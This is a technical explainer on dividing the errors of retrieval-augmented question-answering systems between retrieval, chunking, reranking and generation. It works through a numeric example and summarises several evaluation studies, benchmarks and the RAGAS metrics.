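Suppose a system answers 400 questions, and a judge labels whether the retrieved passages were sufficient for each one.

| Retrieved passages | Questions | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Insufficient | 100 | 24 | 76 (40 abstentions, 36 wrong answers) |
| Total | 400 | 264 | 136 |

Accuracy is 264/400, or 66%. Of the 136 failures, 60 are generation failures, because the generator had the evidence, and 76 are retrieval failures.

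The evaluator then runs the generator on the 76 questions with gold context, and it answers 64 of them correctly. If the retriever had found the evidence for every question, accuracy would have been at most (264 + 64)/400, or 82%. If the generator had instead correctly answered every question for which it had the evidence, accuracy would have been at most (264 + 60)/400, or 81%.

The 82% is a ceiling because a real retriever would return other passages along with the gold ones. If the generator answers only 52 of the 64 correctly in the distractor run, the figure drops to 79%. The 81% is a ceiling because no generator is likely to answer all 60 correctly, especially if some of the gold answers are wrong. It also depends on the 24 correct answers from insufficient passages staying correct. A generator that strictly followed an instruction to use only the passages would abstain on those questions,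 and accuracy would be 75% (300/400).

Both ceilings apply only when one kind of failure is repaired and everything else stays the same. Replacing a whole component could have wider effects. A larger generator might answer some of the 76 questions correctly from its training, and a retriever that returned fewer distractors might prevent some of the 60 generation failures.

The difference between the ceilings is too small to guide a decision. Its margin of error is 5.5 points, by the formula for two systems on the same questions, so the developer may as well start with whichever repair takes less work. Repairing both kinds of failure would give 388 correct answers, or 97%. The system got the other 12 questions wrong even with the gold passages, so they are the first to check for faults.

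Grader errors affect the two counts unequally. The judge from the earlier labelling example, which rejects 8% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, would have wrongly rejected about 21 of the 60 answers, if none of them were abstentions. On the other questions, it would have wrongly rejected only about 2 of the 36 answers marked wrong, because the system answered few of those questions correctly. A strict grader makes the generator look worse than it is, and exact match would do so even more.

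The split also depends on what the generator was supposed to do without evidence. If it was instructed to abstain, the 40 abstentions are failures of retrieval alone, and the 36 wrong answers are failures of both components, because the retriever missed the evidence and the generator answered anyway.

### How poor gold passages shift the blame to the generator

All of this assumes that the gold passages contain the evidence. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For 756 of the questions, a program found a passage containing the gold answer string and put it first in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed closed-book, or about 21% with a more lenient string rule. Pandey concludes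 that the main bottleneck for models of this size is using the passages, not finding them.

The study may have counted many retrieval failures as generation failures. Its collection was a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, chosen by article title, so it probably lacked the source article for most questions. Many of the 756 passages must then have contained the answer string by chance, like a passage about a railway that opened in 1887. This would explain why Qwen2.5-7B wrote something with little connection to the passage in 61% of the failures. In another 24% it declined to answer, which is the right response to an irrelevant passage.

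The evaluator can prevent this by applying the content label to both the gold and the retrieved passages, and by reading a sample.

Another of Pandey's results does not depend on the quality of the passages. When the passage was in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly answered 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly closed-book. In a smaller test, telling Qwen2.5-3B that it could rely on its own knowledge did not help much. It scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% when told to use the passages, and 19.5% with no passages. Small generators can therefore do worse with a retriever than without one, and detecting this requires a closed-book run.

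### How much accuracy retrieval costs on MultiHop-RAG

In October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared something close to a distractor run with normal retrieval, using 50 multi-fact questions sampled from MultiHop-RAG, which is built on news articles. In one condition, the model received every article containing a needed fact plus 20 random others, about 58,000 tokens in total. In the other, a retriever searched all 609 articles and gave the model the top *k* passages of 256 tokens.

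| | Gold articles and 20 others | Top 10 passages | Top 200 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gold facts in the prompt | 100% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5, correct answers | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct answers | 82% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, correct answers | 78% | 44% | 66% |

With ten passages, accuracy was 26 to 34 points lower than with the gold articles. For most questions, the retriever found at least one of the needed facts, but it rarely found all of them. However, the retriever had to search 609 articles, while the model in the other condition had only about two dozen to read. Banerjee and colleagues therefore present the gap as the effect of searching the whole collection, not as proof that long prompts are better than retrieval. The sample was only fifty questions, but three open-weight models showed gaps of 13 to 36 points on 200 questions.

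The top 200 passages come to about 51,000 tokens, close to the length of the other prompt, but accuracy with them was still 8 to 12 points lower. Missing facts could explain most of that gap, because the passages still lacked at least one needed fact for 10% of the questions. Splitting articles into passages may also have removed context that the models needed.

GPT-5 answered 60% of the 50 questions correctly with ten passages, although the passages contained all the gold facts for only 28%. At least 16 answers were therefore correct without the full evidence. If an evaluator counted every incomplete set of gold facts as a retrieval failure, many of those failures would be on questions that the model answered correctly.

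A second test in the same study compared full papers with retrieval, using the same 11 research papers for both. Each question concerned one paper. On the 38 answerable questions, all five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with full papers than with the best retrieval setup, on a judge's scale from 0 to 1. Over all 50 questions, the two conditions scored roughly the same. The systems with retrieval abstained on 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, and abstaining also earned them credit on the 12 unanswerable ones. Evaluators should attribute errors separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because otherwise a retriever's misses can raise the score.

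### FRAMES and BrowseComp-Plus

Two public datasets make the control runs easier because they come with the evidence for each question.

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna et al., 2024) introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each need between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles. The dataset lists the needed articles, so an evaluator can compare runs with no articles, retrieved articles and all the needed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 41% of the questions correctly with no articles, 47% with four articles from BM25, 66% after several rounds of searching, and 73% with all the needed articles. Better retrieval might have closed the 26-point gap between a single search and all the needed articles, but the model still missed 27% of the questions when it had the evidence. Current models know more and reason better, so these figures don't show how today's systems would perform, and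 anyone using the set now should first measure leakage again.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) adapts BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts that an agent has to find on the web. Agents tested on BrowseComp use different search engines on a changing web, so their scores reflect the quality of both the model and the search engine. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so an evaluator can change the retriever while keeping the agent the same. The collection includes human-checked supporting documents for 830 questions, along with misleading documents on similar topics. Changing only the retriever, from BM25 to an embedding model, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%.

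### Matched contexts

In the worked example, the system answered 80% of the questions correctly when the passages were sufficient and 24% when they were not. The passages do not account for all of that gap, because the two groups contain different questions. A question about a famous event, for example, is probably easier for both the retriever and the generator. Matched contexts, which Setiawan also used, remove the difference in questions by pairing the same question with several sets of passages.

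Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, built such a set from 2,391 questions in TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They replaced the real names with invented ones and gave each question three sets of five documents:

- **Sufficient:** the gold document and four documents from BM25 that lack the answer.
- **Insufficient:** five documents from BM25, none of them gold.
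- **Conflicting:** the gold document, a copy of it with a different answer, and three documents from BM25.

For the lighthouse question, the conflicting set could contain the harbour report with 1887 and a copy with 1891. The system should answer from the first set, decline to answer from the second, and report the conflict in the third. The table shows how often three models chose the right response, averaged over four prompts.

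| Model | Answered when sufficient | Declined when insufficient | Reported the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 94% | 58% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 41% | 97% | 44% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 66% | 76% |

OLMo almost always declined when it should have, but it also failed to answer 59% of the questions for which it had the evidence. Both columns use the same questions, so the difference comes from the generator's reluctance to answer, not from question difficulty. These figures show only which kind of response a model gave, so a wrong answer from sufficient documents still counts as the right kind of response. An evaluator using this design for attribution should also grade the answers.

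Huq and colleagues also checked whether the documents' wording revealed which set they belonged to. A classifier that saw only the words was right 35.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among three options. Their leakage check is less convincing. Without documents, the models scored 24% to 36% at choosing among the three responses, and Huq and colleagues conclude that the models could not recall the answers. But a model that always gives an answer scores 33% whether or not the answer is right. Comparing the closed-book answers with the gold answers would have tested recall directly.

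The models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing the prompt, often seemed to contain information missing from their responses. A simple classifier trained on these activations identified the right response up to 91% of the time. Some failures with insufficient or conflicting documents may therefore be easier to fix than failures caused by a lack of ability.

Matched contexts also cover conflicting passages, which a split between sufficient and insufficient passages misses. If the content label marks the evidence as present but also records a passage with a different answer, as with the harbour report and the tourist leaflet, the evaluator should count the error as a conflict. Whether to fix it in the retriever, the generator or the archive depends on whether the leaflet belongs in the archive.

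### Faithfulness and the RAGAS scores

Many teams have no gold passages and rely on an LLM judge's faithfulness score. Faithfulness is one of the four main scores in RAGAS, a widely used evaluation framework from 2023. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *ragR* how their version calculates each score.

| Score | What the judge compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Each retrieved passage with the question and answer | Higher when useful passages are near the top |
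| Context recall | The gold answer with the passages | Share of the gold answer's statements that the passages support |
| Faithfulness | The system's answer with the passages | Share of the system's statements that the passages support |
| Answer relevance | The system's answer with the question | Similarity between the question and new questions that a model writes from the answer |

To calculate context precision, the evaluator goes down the ranking to each useful passage, finds what share of the passages so far are useful, and averages these shares. If the only useful passages are the harbour report, ranked second, and the town history, ranked fifth, the shares are 1/2 and 2/5, and context precision is 0.45.

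Suppose the retriever returns the leaflet and the harbour report, and the generator answers 1886 from the leaflet. Context recall is 1 because the harbour report supports the gold answer. Faithfulness is 1 because the leaflet supports the system's answer. Answer relevance is high because the reply addresses the question directly. The answer is still wrong, but none of the four scores shows this because none compares the system's answer with the gold answer.

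| | Passages support the answer | Passages do not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 1887, from the harbour report | 1887, from memory, when the passages cover only mooring fees |
| **Wrong** | 1886, from the leaflet | 1902, from no source |

*RAG-Stress* (2026) deliberately induces wrong answers that are faithful to the evidence. It takes questions that a model answers correctly closed-book, edits one statement in the evidence to support a wrong answer of the same type, and counts how often the model adopts that answer. As a control, it also asks the questions with unedited evidence. A model that follows its passages closely will score poorly on this test but well on faithfulness.

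Do Rosario and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler signal, the presence of sources. Most of the wrong answers from the commercial products they tested came with retrieved sources that were related to the question but did not settle it. In a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures in pilot runs, the retrieved text contained the gold answer, but the product still abstained or answered incorrectly. By contrast, 89% of its abstentions on answerable questions in the main test came when the search returned no sources. With a log that records only whether the search returned something, an evaluator could identify those misses but would wrongly attribute many other retrieval failures to the generator.

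The opposite case, a correct answer without support, is hard to count. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, sorted a system's answers to 59 questions about medical guidelines by whether the retrieved passages contained the gold answer and whether a judge found that the answer followed the passages.

| | Answer follows the passages | Answer does not follow the passages |
|---|---|---|
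| **Passages contain the gold answer** | 49.2%, "effective use" | 8.5%, "information blindness" |
| **Passages lack the gold answer** | 33.9%, "lucky guess" | 8.5%, "correct rejection" |

Sivakumar and colleagues describe a lucky guess as a correct answer that the evidence does not support, but neither test checks whether the answer is correct. The first column totals 49 questions, and the system answered only 42 correctly, so at least 7 of the 49 answers were wrong. Some of the "lucky guesses" are probably faithful wrong answers, like 1886 from the leaflet. Others may be correct answers from passages whose wording the automatic test failed to match. The passages contained the gold answer for 34 questions, so the system gave at least 8 of its 42 correct answers when the gold answer was not in the passages.

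Faithfulness scores also depend on whether the judge can spot the rare unsupported statement. Rehman and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with two human annotators on 383 statements from answers about three documents. The judge agreed with the annotators on 90% to 93% of the statements, but kappa was only between −0.01 and 0.30. Nearly all the statements were supported, and the judge and the annotators seldom flagged the same ones as unsupported. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current judge may do better, but the evaluator should still test that judge on answers known to lack support.

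Abstentions need separate handling because an answer such as "I don't know" contains no statements for the faithfulness judge to check, and its answer relevance is 0 even when abstaining was right.

### Errors between the retriever and the generator

Dividing errors between retrieval and generation leaves out several steps. The system splits documents into chunks before the search. A reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, may then discard some of them. Other software puts the rest into the prompt and cuts off whatever exceeds the generator's input limit.

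Muthyam (June 2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tracked 500 SQuAD questions through each step, using passages of 80 to 140 tokens and deleting leftover pieces of 20 tokens or fewer. With 80-token passages, 23 of the 500 answers were lost before retrieval, either deleted with a leftover piece or split between passages. With 140-token passages, only 3 were lost. The study counted retrieval as successful if it returned any piece of the right paragraph, even if the answer had already been lost. Dividing errors only between retrieval and generation would then attribute the resulting wrong answers to the generator.

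Muthyam also varied the number of passages. The table shows averages over all the passage lengths.

| Passages (*k*) | Right paragraph retrieved | Answer string in the prompt | Token F1 | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

Retrieval improved with every added passage, but the answers were best with three passages. Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the generator, or that the software cut off part of the prompt. The generator, FLAN-T5-base, is a small, older model, and the study limited its input to 512 tokens. The prompt put the question after the passages, so cutting off the end would have removed the question.

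Truncation seems to be at least part of the explanation. With 140-token passages, exact match was 26.0% for four passages and 45.4% for five. Distraction alone should not make five passages so much better than four, but the rules for packing passages into the prompt could. A log of the exact prompt would settle this by showing whether the question was still there.

The peak at three passages is not a general rule. In the MultiHop-RAG test, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58% with 4 passages to 76% with 100, and the other two models also did better with far longer prompts. To find the best *k* for a particular generator, an evaluator has to measure answer accuracy as well as retrieval.

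*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri et al., 2025) divides errors more finely, into 16 types across four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. In one chunking error, the question was which platform a holiday company had introduced in April 2019. The passage began just after the sentence that named an online booking platform, so the text the generator received called it only "this user-friendly platform". In one reranking error, the retriever found both defendants' sentences for a comparison, but the reranker dropped one.

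The researchers then automated the labelling. Their program attributes an error to the generator if enough of the needed passages reached it, and otherwise to the reranker if the reranker lost some of them. If neither applies, an LLM checks whether the gold passages contain the key concepts of the question. The program attributes the error to the retriever if they do and to chunking if they do not. On 377 errors the researchers had labelled by hand, the program chose the same stage 57.8% of the time.

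Combining the three stages before the generator into one gives the usual two-way split and raises the agreement to 76%. But people placed 75% of the errors before the generator, so a program that never attributed an error to the generator would have reached 75% agreement. Cohen's kappa for the two-way split is about 0.41. The program also attributed too many errors to the generator, 122 compared with 93 by people.

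Even rough labels can help a developer decide what to change. Leung and colleagues split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the generator, then reran the same 3,108 questions.

| Stage blamed by the program | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

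The changes removed 314 errors from the earlier stages, but generation errors rose by 16, so the total fell by only 298. Some questions that had failed for lack of evidence probably now had the evidence but failed in generation, like the 12 questions in the worked example. The longer prompts may also have distracted the generator. Either way, the number of retrieval errors was an overestimate of how many wrong answers fixing retrieval would correct.

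### Systems that search repeatedly

Many current systems let the generator search several times, basing each query on earlier results. To find the age of the first lighthouse keeper, an agent might first search for the keeper's name and then for that person's year of birth. If the first search returns the name of a later keeper, the agent will look up the wrong person's year of birth. Even if the retriever handles that second query perfectly, its passages will lack the needed year, so the second search will look faulty in the log although the error began with the first.

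In August 2026, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested whether anyone could trace such errors to their origin. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and MuSiQue questions that need three facts:

1. Take a run that ended in a correct answer.
2. Change the result of one search, for example by emptying it, replacing it with irrelevant documents, or adding a false or outdated claim.
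3. Let the agent continue from that point and write its own later queries.
4. If the final answer is wrong, ask several methods which search the researchers changed.

The agent usually gave the right answer despite the fault, recovering from 83% of the 584 changes. A method that flagged any search that looked bad would therefore often flag a harmless one. The table covers the 100 runs that failed and gives the share in which each method identified the right search.

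| Method | Fault in search 1 (43 runs) | Fault in search 2 (36 runs) | Fault in search 3 (21 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest search whose passages lack the words of the gold answer | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM judge reads the whole log | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair one search at a time, keep the others, and see whether the answer becomes right | 51% | 25% | 48% |

The word-matching method scores very well in the first column only because it attributed the fault to the first search in 96 of the 100 runs. Early searches seldom contain the words of the final answer, even when they are sound. Guessing among three searches would be right about a third of the time, so the judge did no better than guessing when the fault was in the first or second search. All three methods received the gold answer, which a live system would not have.

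In a second experiment, Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant passage, so that the result still looked normal. They added a method that repairs one search and then lets the agent redo everything after it. When the fault was in the first search, this method was right 92% of the time, compared with 88% for repairing one search and keeping the others, and 43% for the judge. When the fault was in the second search, the new method was right 14% of the time, compared with 59% for repairing one search and keeping the others, and 49% for the judge. The difference between the last two could be chance.

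The drop from 92% to 14% probably comes from the order of the repairs. The method starts by repairing the first search and stops as soon as the answer is correct. But this repair also reruns everything after the first search, so the faulty second search is replaced with a new one that runs on a clean collection. The answer becomes correct, and the method attributes the error to the first search instead of the second.

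One question asked for the president of a new country that had set up a truth commission with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. The agent's searches found Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. When the researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second result, the agent answered that the passages did not provide the president's name. Only the method that repairs one search and keeps the others attributed the failure to the second search. The word-matching method and the method that redoes later searches attributed it to the first, and the judge attributed it to the third.

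The exact percentages are uncertain because few runs failed, and those that did involve different questions for each search. The models' answers also vary from run to run, and the study did not measure how often an unchanged run would fail when the agent resumed it.

An evaluator can still separate searching from answering in such a system by treating all the searches as one stage. The agent first answers using its usual searches. Then the same model answers with all the gold passages provided at once and no search tool. If only the second answer is correct, the fault lies somewhere in the sequence of queries and results. To locate it, the evaluator can repair the searches one at a time, both with and without redoing the later ones, and continue through every search even after a repair succeeds. The log should list every repair that leads to the right answer.
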